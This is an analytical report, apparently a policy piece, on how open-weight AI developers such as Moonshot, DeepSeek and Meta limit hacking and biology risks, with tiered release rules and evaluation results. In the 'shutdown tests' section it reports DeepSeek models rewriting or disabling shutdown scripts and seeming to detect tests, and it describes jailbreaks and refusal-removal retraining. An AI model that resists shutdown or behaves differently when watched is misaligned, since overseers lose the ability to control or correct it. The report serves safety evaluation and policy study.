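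Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. For comparison, it also trained a build with that data left in. In each task of its in-house test, a model received a program, its source code and a short hint, and had to exploit a recently disclosed flaw to run its own code. The flaws were in widely used software such as the Linux kernel, with protections switched on. A model passed a task if it succeeded within three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports scores for two other models.

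| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, build without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

OpenAI didn't make this kind of comparison for gpt-oss. Moonshot's released model failed 19.0% of tasks, twice the other build's 9.5%. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes the other build as a similar version without the risk-reduction measures, so those measures probably caused the gap. They also put the released model behind V4.1-Flash, a rival open model it would otherwise have beaten. That was relevant to Moonshot's stated aim of not extending the frontier of hacking ability with open weights.

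The reduction looks small compared with the model's overall progress. Without the removal, the new training would have raised the score by 57.2 points over Kimi K3. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. K3.1 Pro can still exploit four out of five of these flaws, which Maier rightly calls a high figure for a model with public weights.

An attacker can also make up for a model's lower score by making more attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a model that solved 81.0% of tasks in three attempts would exceed 90.5% by the fifth. In practice it would need more attempts, because models tend to repeat their mistakes, as gpt-oss did in OpenAI's hacking tests.

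The test may have been quite small. All four scores fit a set of 21 tasks, with 19, 18, 17 and 7 solved, although 42 or 63 tasks would fit too. If there were only 21, the model would have solved two fewer tasks with the removal, and that difference could be luck. But one build scored over 90%, so the test had little room to show a difference. The removal might have had a larger effect on harder targets.

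Moonshot does not seem to have tested whether fine-tuning restores the skill. Maier and the news reports describe only the comparison between the two builds, not a test like OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning. The 81.0% therefore measures the model as Moonshot published it, and an attacker with security data could presumably improve on it.

In its launch post on the Kimi website, Moonshot also describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3. The removal therefore seems to have happened after pre-training, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered the pre-training data too. K3.1 Pro probably still had whatever Kimi K3 had learned about security from its original data.

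### Why hacking is harder to filter out than virology

Kimi K3.1 Pro's score rose from 33.3% to 81.0% even though Moonshot had removed the security data from the later training. Unless Moonshot's filter missed a lot, most of the gain must have come from the model getting better at programming in general.

A developer can remove articles about hacking from the training data, but a model sold for coding still has to learn debugging, which requires many of the same skills. Exploiting a flaw and fixing an ordinary bug both involve reading unfamiliar code, working out how the program handles unexpected input, trying something, studying the error and trying again.

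General biology usually isn't enough to work out a specialised fact, such as which mutation researchers observed in a particular experiment, and only a few documents contain the answer. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why filtering worked in their case. They contrast precise knowledge with tendencies that don't require specific knowledge, such as using abusive language or going along with harmful requests. Models trained on data without toxic text were not consistently harder to retrain for harm, and some were easier to trick.

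Filtering therefore can't replace refusal training, though the two seem to work together. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did. Some researchers had feared the opposite, because they thought a model might need to know about a subject to recognise and decline questions on it.

Kimi K3 provides some evidence that missing data can limit a skill too. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the British and American government institutes that test AI models, found K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the leading models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible explanation. If Moonshot had trained K3 partly on answers from Anthropic's Claude, it would have collected few about advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters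 block them. K3 could then have matched Western models on ordinary tests without learning to write exploits.

That explanation is a hypothesis about how Moonshot trained the model. Even if it is correct, the weakness lasted only one release. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, and by October its successor was solving more than twice as many of Moonshot's exploit tasks as K3 had.

The shortage of teaching material that O'Brien and colleagues hope will slow an attacker down is also much less of an obstacle to relearning hacking than to relearning biology. A computer can check at once whether an exploit works, so a model can practise on real software and learn from the results. Checking a biological procedure takes a laboratory and often weeks of work. With K3.1 Pro, an attacker might not bother with retraining, since Moonshot's other build scored less than ten points higher.

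## Chinese developers: from little comment to release rules

In October 2026, Moonshot cut security data from the later training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Six weeks later, DeepSeek published rules for deciding which of its models are safe for anyone to download. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that concern about AI risk was already growing when the two companies released their first reasoning models, almost two years before DeepSeek published its rules.

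### R1 with and without its filter

DeepSeek's fullest early account of its safeguards concerns R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) described the model in *Nature* that September. The freely available version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), includes a long safety report in which DeepSeek acknowledges that sharing a model openly creates risks of misuse.

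On its own services, DeepSeek runs R1 with what it calls a risk control system. After each exchange, software compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the exchange to another model, DeepSeek-V3, with a prompt containing 11 safety standards. V3 checks whether R1's answer breaks any of them, and the system can then retract the exchange. The keyword list saves money because V3 checks only flagged exchanges, but a harmful request that contains none of the keywords never reaches V3.

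DeepSeek published the whole prompt and recommended that anyone offering R1 as a service build a similar system with standards that suit their needs. Meta gives deployers much the same advice and also supplies a ready-made filter.

To measure the system's effect, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. It used GPT-4o to classify each response as unsafe, safe or a rejection. A safe response had to address the question and warn the user about the ethical risk.

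| Model | Unsafe answers | Rejections |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 17.6% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with risk control | 5.3% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 13.8% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 22.0% | 17.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 9.0% | 50.4% |

R1 gave about 282 unsafe answers on its own and 95 with the risk control system. A downloaded copy of R1 run without a filter therefore gave unsafe answers about three times as often as the version on DeepSeek's services. The system also blocked some good answers, which lowered the share of safe answers from 69.2% to 64.2%.

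The gap was wider on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, where R1's safety score was 89.3% with the system and 35.0% without it. DeepSeek attributes the poor result to questions about intellectual property, such as a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", which R1 supplied. The 35.0% score therefore probably makes the downloaded model look more dangerous than it is.

DeepSeek's own standards are also very broad. They forbid advice on hacking and making weapons, as well as swearing, predictions of stock market crashes and help with getting round network restrictions. A test based on them shows fairly well how R1 would behave in a public chatbot, but it shows little about how much R1 could help someone planning a biological attack. The safety report also has no section on copies of R1 retrained for harm.

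DeepSeek published even less about V3.2, which it released in December 2025. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised the company because the model's system card did not mention any safety tests before release. The newsletter accepted that DeepSeek might have run tests without publishing them, and thought V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. It worried that some later model would be, which a developer has to discover before publishing the weights. The criticism seems fair, because DeepSeek already had its 1,120 questions and could at least have reported V3.2's results on them.

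### Kimi K3 and the refusals that were not there

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July, when people could use the model but not yet download it. The institutes found that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations.

One of their tests, ExploitBench, gives a model a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32%, while Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model at hacking in June, scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. On average, those models ran their own code on the target, the most serious outcome, in 20 of the 41 tasks, and K3 did so in none.

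In the other test, the model started with access to a simulated company network of about 20 machines and had to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. Most real networks would be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

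The institutes tested the closed American models with their system-level filters switched off, because the filters would have blocked much of the work. K3 attempted the same kind of work with its safeguards in place.

This may be consistent with Mistral's finding that K3 refused 94% of malicious cyber requests. Mistral took its requests from benchmarks designed to sound malicious, whereas an exploit-development task can look like ordinary security research. K3 could be good at recognising openly criminal requests and still help when the same job is presented as a technical exercise.

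It is unclear whether Moonshot responded to the assessment. Moonshot said it cut K3.1 Pro's security data because the model was getting better at hacking. The cut affects what the model can do, not which requests it declines.

### When there is little to remove

Removing a model's refusals gives an attacker only the answers the model would have refused. K3's refusals did not interfere with the institutes' hacking tests, so retraining it to stop refusing would have helped an attacker little on those tasks. OpenAI found much the same when it retrained gpt-oss for hacking, because the released model had never refused OpenAI's test challenges.

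Mistral's refusal rates give a rough idea of how much an attacker could gain by removing refusals from other developers' models. Without refusals, Mistral Large 4 would answer an additional 97% of the malicious cyber requests, compared with only 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was already answering the rest.

Weak refusals are therefore not reassuring, because attackers don't need to retrain the model, and people without the skill or patience to do so can misuse it too. They also simplify a developer's decision about whether to publish the weights. If the refusals hardly matter, the danger of publishing depends almost entirely on what the model can do.

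The effect of removing a model's refusals can vary by subject. A model that readily helps with hacking may still refuse questions about pathogens, so removing its refusals could make a great difference there. The British and American institutes tested K3 only on hacking.

### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy for managing what it calls systemic risk. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives one of the fullest accounts of it.

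DeepSeek says it will continue to publish weights. It argues that this speeds up research, helps the economy, lets outsiders inspect how a model behaves, and lets users keep their data under local control. It also argues that defenders benefit from models they can adapt, and that society becomes less dependent on any single system. Some recent evidence supports the point about defenders. The Decoder reports that in July the model-sharing site Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off a hacking attempt by OpenAI's models.

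Under the policy, however, DeepSeek assesses a model separately for each way of releasing it. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that approval for the website and API does not carry over to the weights. DeepSeek could therefore launch a model as a hosted service with filters, without letting people download it.

The policy covers four risk areas:

- cyberattacks
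- chemical and biological risks
- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving or persuading people on a large scale
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model

In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available for that kind of release can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. As 刘 points out, DeepSeek treats a model that is able to deceive people differently from one that is also inclined to. This distinction is useful for a hosted model but less so for published weights, because someone can retrain the model to change its inclinations.

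Before publishing any model, DeepSeek must also test it without the filters it runs on its servers. It then places the model in one of three tiers by comparing it with existing models.

| Tier | Ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted models | An analysis of the model against DeepSeek's red lines, strict safeguards, tests without server filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval from the ethics committee |
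| L3 | At or above the leading hosted models | A red-line analysis showing a safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally, and approval from the ethics committee |

A red line here is a level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept. The safety margin is the difference between that level and the risk that remains with safeguards in place.

If DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it will not go ahead with the release. It can pause, switch to another version of the model, or remove the dangerous ability.

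### One model in two tiers

DeepSeek chooses a tier separately for each risk area, rather than by a model's overall ranking, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

| Test | Strongest open-weight model | Leading hosted model | DeepSeek's new model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks solved | 60% | 85% | 70% | L2 |
| Biology questions answered | 50% | 75% | 40% | L1 |

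The biology result creates no extra work, but the hacking result means DeepSeek would have to meet the L2 conditions before publishing any of the weights, because nobody can publish a model's biology knowledge separately from the rest. If the model had solved 86% of the hacking tasks, it would have been in L3, and DeepSeek could not have published the weights without finding a safety margin.

Now suppose that a week before the release, a competitor publishes an open-weight model that solves 75% of the hacking tasks. DeepSeek's model hasn't changed, but it is now in L1 for both areas and no longer needs the committee's approval.

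The idea behind this is sensible, because DeepSeek's model probably adds little to the risk if attackers can already download something better. But the boundary between L1 and L2 rises whenever any company publishes a stronger model, even a company with no safety policy. The boundary between L2 and L3 also rises as hosted models improve. A model that would need a documented safety margin today might therefore not need one next year, even if nobody has got better at defending against it.

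DeepSeek has a partial answer. 程 reports that for each risk DeepSeek estimates, it will record how severe and likely the harm is, how uncertain the estimate is, and how much the model adds to the risk, both on its own and cumulatively. The cumulative figure could reveal a series of small increases in risk that together are dangerous, a problem that OpenAI's researchers also raised when they tested gpt-oss. It is unclear how much that figure would count for a model in L1.

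### Safeguards that last after release

For models in L2, DeepSeek says it will prioritize safeguards that still work after release. Filters on its own servers don't qualify. Refusal training is borderline because it remains in the downloaded model, but determined retraining can remove it. Of the methods developers have described, filtering the training data probably fits best, although the evidence on how long its effects last is mixed.

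DeepSeek says it checks the sources of its pre-training data and strictly cleans and filters the text. But it mentions this as one of its general safeguards, and it is unclear whether the filters remove material about weapons or hacking.

The other measures for open-weight models mostly provide information. DeepSeek will publish a model card with every general-purpose model. It will monitor public reports and research about the models it has released, and people can report problems to it. What it learns could help DeepSeek make its next model safer, but not the copies already in circulation.

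Each model card will have to confirm that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy, list the risk areas, summarise the results (including any from outside testers), and explain why DeepSeek decided to release the model. If a similar rule had applied a year earlier, DeepSeek would have had to include the kind of information that Transformer found missing from V3.2's card.

### Who decides, and what outsiders can check

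The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), they come from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and DeepSeek may invite outside experts when necessary. Some members will therefore come from teams that want the model to launch. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that manage releases. This should help protect test results from commercial pressure, but the committee still has to decide how to act on the results.

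ChinaTechNews identifies two gaps in the policy. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and it does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margins for its most capable models.

The first gap is easier to defend, because a fixed limit on one test can become outdated within months and a company can train a model to stay just under it. OpenAI also describes its decision about gpt-oss as a holistic judgement. The second gap is more serious, because a judgement is hard to trust when nobody outside the company can examine it. DeepSeek could place a model in L3, decide that the margin was wide enough and publish the weights. Outsiders would get a summary of the reasons in the model card, but they might not be able to tell how wide the margin was.

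### Does "without filters" mean without refusals?

Published accounts of the policy describe tests without "service-layer" guardrails, meaning the filters on DeepSeek's servers. 程 lists these separately from the safety that DeepSeek trains into the model. Read literally, the rule therefore requires testing the model as first downloaded, with its refusals intact. Google tested Gemma 4 in much the same condition.

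That is a more realistic test than one of the hosted service, but it does not cover safeguard removal. It could also lead DeepSeek to choose the wrong tier. In OpenAI's long-form biology test, refusals hid most of gpt-oss's knowledge. If DeepSeek counted refusals as failures, it could place a model in L1 even though a copy without safeguards would belong in L2.

Other parts of the policy suggest that DeepSeek should go further. DeepSeek wants to know what a model can do as well as what it tends to do, and refusals make ability harder to measure. It also can't know which safeguards last after release unless somebody tries to remove them. DeepSeek may already run such tests internally. The policy would be much clearer if it required a test with the refusals trained away, at least for L2 and L3.

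### Concordia AI's evaluation of V4 Pro

A week before publishing the policy, DeepSeek let an outside organisation report on one of its models. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) examines the version of V4 Pro that DeepSeek released on 13 August. DeepSeek commissioned the work from Concordia, a safety consultancy in Beijing, and the two agreed the payment in advance. Concordia designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings.

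The arrangement gave Concordia more independence than METR had when it reviewed OpenAI's method. But Concordia is not a complete outsider, because DeepSeek's policy, according to ChinaTechNews, refers to red-line categories from a risk framework that Concordia wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia published its findings more than three months after the model's release, too late to affect the decision to publish the weights.

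According to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), Concordia ran 36 evaluations. Sixteen measured what the model could do, 13 how it tended to behave, and seven how well its safeguards withstood attacks. The evaluations covered DeepSeek's four risk areas, with biology and chemistry counted separately.

Concordia found V4 Pro less dangerous in every area than the best closed and open-weight models. V4 Pro could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat experts or other human baselines on some tests and might help with practical problems such as troubleshooting lab work.

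Based on these findings, V4 Pro would probably have been in L1 throughout if the policy had existed in August. But DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash outscored Mistral Large 4 on an index of security skills and Kimi K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's exploit tasks, so it may well have been the open-weight model best at hacking when DeepSeek released it in October. If so, it would have needed the committee's approval.

### The shutdown tests

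In some tests, Concordia checked whether V4 Pro would interfere with a shutdown script, a short program that switches the model off. The model rewrote the script to avoid shutdown in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.

Concordia often found signs that V4 Pro recognised the shutdown tests as tests, and a model may behave differently when it does. In real work, V4 Pro might leave the script alone more or less often than these figures suggest. The tests also don't establish that it wants to survive, since a model trained to finish its tasks may treat a shutdown as an obstacle.

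Fangcun AI, another Chinese safety group, found a similar tendency in V4.1 Flash. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun also found that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested. The group worked without DeepSeek's funding or help.

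The two results involve different models and conditions, so the similarity between 40% and 39% may be a coincidence. But Fangcun's test suggests that a clear instruction can make a large difference, and a deployer can add one to a downloaded model at no cost. Instructions are easy to remove, but that matters less here than it does for misuse, because few people who run an AI agent want it to resist being switched off.

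### Attacks on V4 Pro's safeguards

Concordia also tried to jailbreak V4 Pro, adapting its attacks as it went. The model's safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100 across the risk areas. Adding guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. Concordia concluded that the model's safety depends on how people deploy it, and that the model breaks safety rules much more often without guardrails.

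Stan (2026) notes in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that the American research group FAR.AI had earlier called the model's built-in safeguards brittle. DeepSeek did not respond to the *South China Morning Post*'s request for comment on Concordia's report.

Concordia tested the model only through an API, without examining or altering the weights. Its results "without guardrails" therefore apply to a model that still had its refusal training. A copy with its refusals removed would presumably score even lower on safety, though scores had already dropped by up to 65 points and may have had little room to fall further. The more important unknown is whether retraining could make V4 Pro more capable in biology or hacking. OpenAI tried to measure this for gpt-oss, but it can't be measured with Concordia's method.

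### Alibaba, Z.ai and MiniMax

Alibaba has put more effort than DeepSeek into filters that other people can run. In September 2025 it released Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. One version checks a complete message, as Llama Guard does. The other checks the main model's answer as the model writes it, so the deployer's software can stop a harmful answer partway through.

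Alibaba's Qwen3Guard filter sorts text into safe, unsafe and "controversial", and the deployer decides how to treat the controversial group. A school might block controversial answers that a newspaper would allow. Alibaba designed the filter to work in 119 languages and dialects. If it is accurate in most of them, it could be valuable, because Llama Guard 4 is much weaker outside English.

Z.ai made a public commitment on severe risks before DeepSeek did. Then called Zhipu AI, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories agreed to define what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The commitments are voluntary and apply to both open-weight and hosted models.

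Much of the evidence about Z.ai's models comes from other organisations' work, including Mistral's refusal test and the British and American assessment of Kimi K3. GLM-5.2 led open-weight models in hacking before K3. If DeepSeek had built such a model, its new policy would have required a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. It is unclear whether Z.ai carried out a similar review or has ever tested a GLM model with its refusals trained away.

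MiniMax launched its flagship model, M4, in the same week that DeepSeek published its policy. TechNode highlighted M4's ability to handle a million tokens at once and its support for Chinese chips. It is also unclear whether MiniMax tested the model for dangerous abilities before launching it.

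## When developers say they will withhold weights

DeepSeek's tiers are a recent version of an earlier promise by several Western companies to test their models for catastrophic dangers and withhold any that are too dangerous to release. This promise matters more for open weights than for hosted models, because a company that misjudges a hosted model can quickly add a filter.

Developers' promises to withhold weights are in their safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve frameworks as they stood in December 2025, including those of OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Nvidia, a chipmaker that also releases models. Meta has since rewritten its framework. Mistral had not published one by June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence for its index.

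| Framework | Threshold | Open release | Tests without safeguards | If a model crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, version 2 (7 April 2026) | "High": release could substantially contribute to a catastrophe | Separate rules, which assume attackers can retrain the model | Yes, with extra training in dangerous subjects | Release only if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" |
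| OpenAI, version 2 (current in December 2025) | "High": significantly increases existing risks of severe harm | Special tests for gpt-oss | Yes for gpt-oss, including retraining for harm | No deployment until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
| Google, version 3.0 (current in December 2025) | "Critical capability levels": heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards | Gemma 4 report cites the framework but gives no results | General promise to measure full ability; Gemma 4's published safety tests kept its refusals | Safeguards, with conditions for halting deployment or development |
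| Amazon (current in December 2025) | "Critical capability thresholds": could cause severe risks to public safety | Unclear for Ergo | General promise to measure full ability; unclear for Ergo | Safeguards, with conditions for halting deployment |
| Nvidia (current in December 2025) | None, by METR's count | Not among the factors that set a model's risk category | No promise to measure full ability, by METR's count | Safeguards, with conditions for halting development |
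| Mistral | No framework by June 2026 | None | None | None |

OpenAI and Google may have changed some of these details. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that both had been publishing and updating fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU.

METR compared the frameworks on nine features, which did not include separate treatment of open weights. Several entries in the table therefore describe what a company did with a particular model, and the company could act differently next time.

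The last column shows that METR found conditions for halting deployment but not development in Amazon's framework, and the reverse in Nvidia's. For open weights, the promise to halt deployment is more useful, since nobody outside the company can get an unpublished model's weights without stealing them.

The thresholds also leave a lot to judgement, because words such as "significantly" and "severe" can cover very different levels of danger. The institute complained that the frameworks sometimes lack numbers, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. It recommended that OpenAI end its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, which reviewed the gpt-oss tests.

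### Meta's path from "Do not release"

Meta published its first Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. The change log in the April 2026 version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* shows how much the company's position has changed since then.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main standard for a dangerous model | It would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | It could "substantially contribute to" one |
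| Critical risk | "Stop" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| High risk | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Moderate or lower risk | "Release" | "Deploy" |
| Risk areas | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological | The same, plus loss of control |

Meta's 2025 rules were strict about dangerous models, but few models would have counted as dangerous. Meta defines a "uniquely enabling" model as the essential controlling factor in the outcome. A model would hardly meet that definition if an attacker could use a rival's model instead. Under the 2026 standard, the model only has to be a material factor. More models should therefore reach the high level, but reaching it no longer rules out release.

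Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version "more rigorous". That is partly fair, because Meta named the people responsible for decisions, promised a report with each major release, and described its tests in much more detail. But it also gave up its clearest promise about weights. The Future of Life Institute lists Meta with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies that have weakened or dropped pledges to pause when a model approaches a red line. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

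### How the 2026 rules treat open weights

Meta plans its tests around the attackers it expects. These are people who can only send prompts if the model is hosted, but they also include people who can keep training the model if its weights are open. Meta promises to train an open-weight model further in dangerous subjects before release, to estimate the most it could do. This is close to OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning, and Meta has made it a standing rule.

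The hacking tests have two stages. Meta begins with simple exercises and measures how often the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If the result is below 75% in every category, Meta rates the cyber risk from hacking as moderate or lower and skips the second stage. This threshold is fairly low for a capable model, since one that solved each exercise on just 13% of independent attempts would score about 75%.

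If a model reaches 75% in any category, Meta treats it as high-risk and will not deploy it until the company has run harder tests. In one of these tests, the model attacks a company-sized network with standard defences. A single complete attack in ten attempts could be enough for a high-risk rating if the model set off no alarms. Kimi K3 completed one attack in ten attempts when the British and American institutes tested it, but their simulated network had no active defenders, so it is hard to know how Meta would have rated the model.

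Meta gives an example of the refusals it would require in biology from a model above the moderate level. The model should refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the requests in BioTIER, a test set of requests that could support work on biological weapons. Under a typical set of jailbreaks, the minimum falls to 40%. Meta says it may set higher minimums where the model or the type of release is riskier.

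Such percentages mean little for a downloaded model. OpenAI cut gpt-oss's refusal rate to almost nothing with a little extra training, and Meta's rules assume that attackers can do the same to open weights. Read strictly, the rules therefore do not let Meta count ordinary refusal training as the safeguard that makes a high-risk open model acceptable. Meta would have to remove the dangerous ability or find refusals that survive retraining. Until it can do either, "Deploy with mitigations" should lead to the same decision about weights as "Do not release" did.

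Meta's requirement can be read more loosely, because safeguards must withstand only attacks that are "realistic" for the release. Meta decides which attacks those are and may consider what they would cost an attacker. If it assumed that few dangerous people would pay to retrain a very large model, it could treat refusals as a stronger safeguard.

### The Muse Spark decision

Meta (2026) reported in July that it could not rule out high risk in either cybersecurity or chemistry and biology if Muse Spark 1.1 had no safeguards. It added several layers of safeguards, judged the remaining risk moderate or lower, and released the model.

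A month later Meta announced that it would publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Fortune (2026) described it as Meta's most advanced model on the market at the time and linked the decision to an essay in which Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models were critical to challenging DeepSeek and Moonshot. Meta published the weights in October as Muse Spark Open.

Version 1.2 is presumably at least as capable as 1.1, so Meta needed a reason to think that a retrained copy would not be high-risk. Meta says its test results "demonstrate strong safeguards across risk categories measured". This seems to describe the model as released, though Meta may also have run the extra training that version 2 requires.

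Meta may also have been applying different rules. By October it was calling its policy the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, so version 2 may no longer be current.

Meta put detailed results in the model card, but it promised the full evaluation report "soon", when people could already download the weights. Under either set of rules, a reader who found a mistake in the report would be too late to affect the release.

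Meta withheld Muse Wonder, a stronger model, for security and performance reasons. This shows that Meta is willing to withhold weights, but it is less clear that it did so because the model reached a threshold. A company may also withhold its best model so that it can charge for access.

### Dangerous compared with what?

The frameworks differ most over what they compare a model's danger with. OpenAI's high threshold in biology depends on how much the model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. For one of its weapons thresholds, Google uses a world without generative AI as the baseline. Neither threshold should move when a competitor releases a new model.

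Other developers compare a release with models that people can already get. DeepSeek bases its tiers on this comparison, though it also has red lines. OpenAI used the comparison as supporting evidence for gpt-oss, which Wallace and colleagues found might slightly increase the biological abilities of open models. Thinking Machines Lab did much the same for Inkling but considered the comparison insufficient by itself.

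Meta mixes the two approaches. Its framework covers only outcomes that people could not cause with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. But in its uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, the comparison group can use existing AI models. Meta also defended Muse Glimmer partly by arguing that people could already download models at least as capable. That small model would probably have passed by either measure, but it is unclear which measure Meta would follow if a future model passed only by comparison with other models.

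Moonshot's principle is that its open weights should not extend the frontier of cyber capability. This seems to have made a difference to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which would have beaten DeepSeek V4.1-Flash on Moonshot's exploit tasks if Moonshot had not removed security data from its training.

But if DeepSeek's model had scored 95%, Moonshot's principle would have let the company release the stronger build of K3.1 Pro, which scored 90.5%, instead of weakening it. That build would have been equally useful to a criminal in either case.

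It also matters whether Moonshot's definition of the frontier includes hosted models. K3.1 Pro is close to the best hosted models on tasks other than hacking. Kimi reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. If hosted models set the frontier for hacking too, a developer could release the weights of a model only slightly weaker than Astra, which OpenAI rates "Critical" in cybersecurity, and people could run it without Astra's filters.

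A rule that open models must stay some months behind hosted ones has a similar weakness, because it delays a dangerous ability without limiting it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier at hacking. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. With the newer gap, if a hosted model became able to do something catastrophic in January, an open model would be able to do it between May and August. Defenders could use those months to prepare, but only if they knew that the hosted model had the ability.

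### Six small steps past a limit

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 teams of novices attempt a dangerous laboratory task and 10 would succeed without AI. One developer sets a fixed limit and will not publish a model that would let more than 30 teams succeed. The others compare their model with the best one already available for download, and will publish theirs if it would let at most four more teams succeed.

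| Release | Teams that succeed | Added to the best earlier model | Added since before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | | |
| Model A | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Model B | 17 | 4 | 7 |
| Model C | 20 | 3 | 10 |
| Model D | 24 | 4 | 14 |
| Model E | 28 | 4 | 18 |
| Model F | 31 | 3 | 21 |

Every model passes the comparison, including F, so each developer can truthfully say that its own release changed little. Together, the releases have added 21 successful teams, more than tripling the number, but no one had to justify that total increase.

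The fixed limit would have stopped F but none of the others, preventing only three successes because E was already available. If a seventh company with no safety policy then published a model that let 35 teams succeed, withholding F would prevent none.

The example therefore supports both sides. A comparison is the right way to estimate what one release will change, but it is a poor way to control the total. A fixed limit controls the total only if every developer able to exceed it agrees to stop.

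Competition makes fixed limits hard to keep. The Future of Life Institute found that some developers now make their promises to pause conditional on what competitors do. Such a developer has an absolute threshold on paper, but would abandon it if a model crossed it while adding little risk beyond that of competitors' models.

### "They could download another one"

Developers usually defend a release by arguing that withholding a model would change little when equally capable ones are available. Google made this argument for the first Gemma in 2024, and Meta made it for Muse Glimmer in 2026. It is a good argument when the models are equally capable, and a company that ignored it could give up a useful product without protecting anyone.

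It is hard to establish that two models are equal. Models that score the same on a hacking test may differ in biology, and one may run on a laptop while the other needs a rack of expensive chips. They may also respond differently to retraining, so a developer would have to retrain both before comparing them. OpenAI did not retrain the rival models it compared with gpt-oss.

The argument also gives little support to the first company to publish a model at a new level of ability, because no equivalent is available yet. DeepSeek's rules reflect this and call for more checks on a model that would be the most capable open-weight model.

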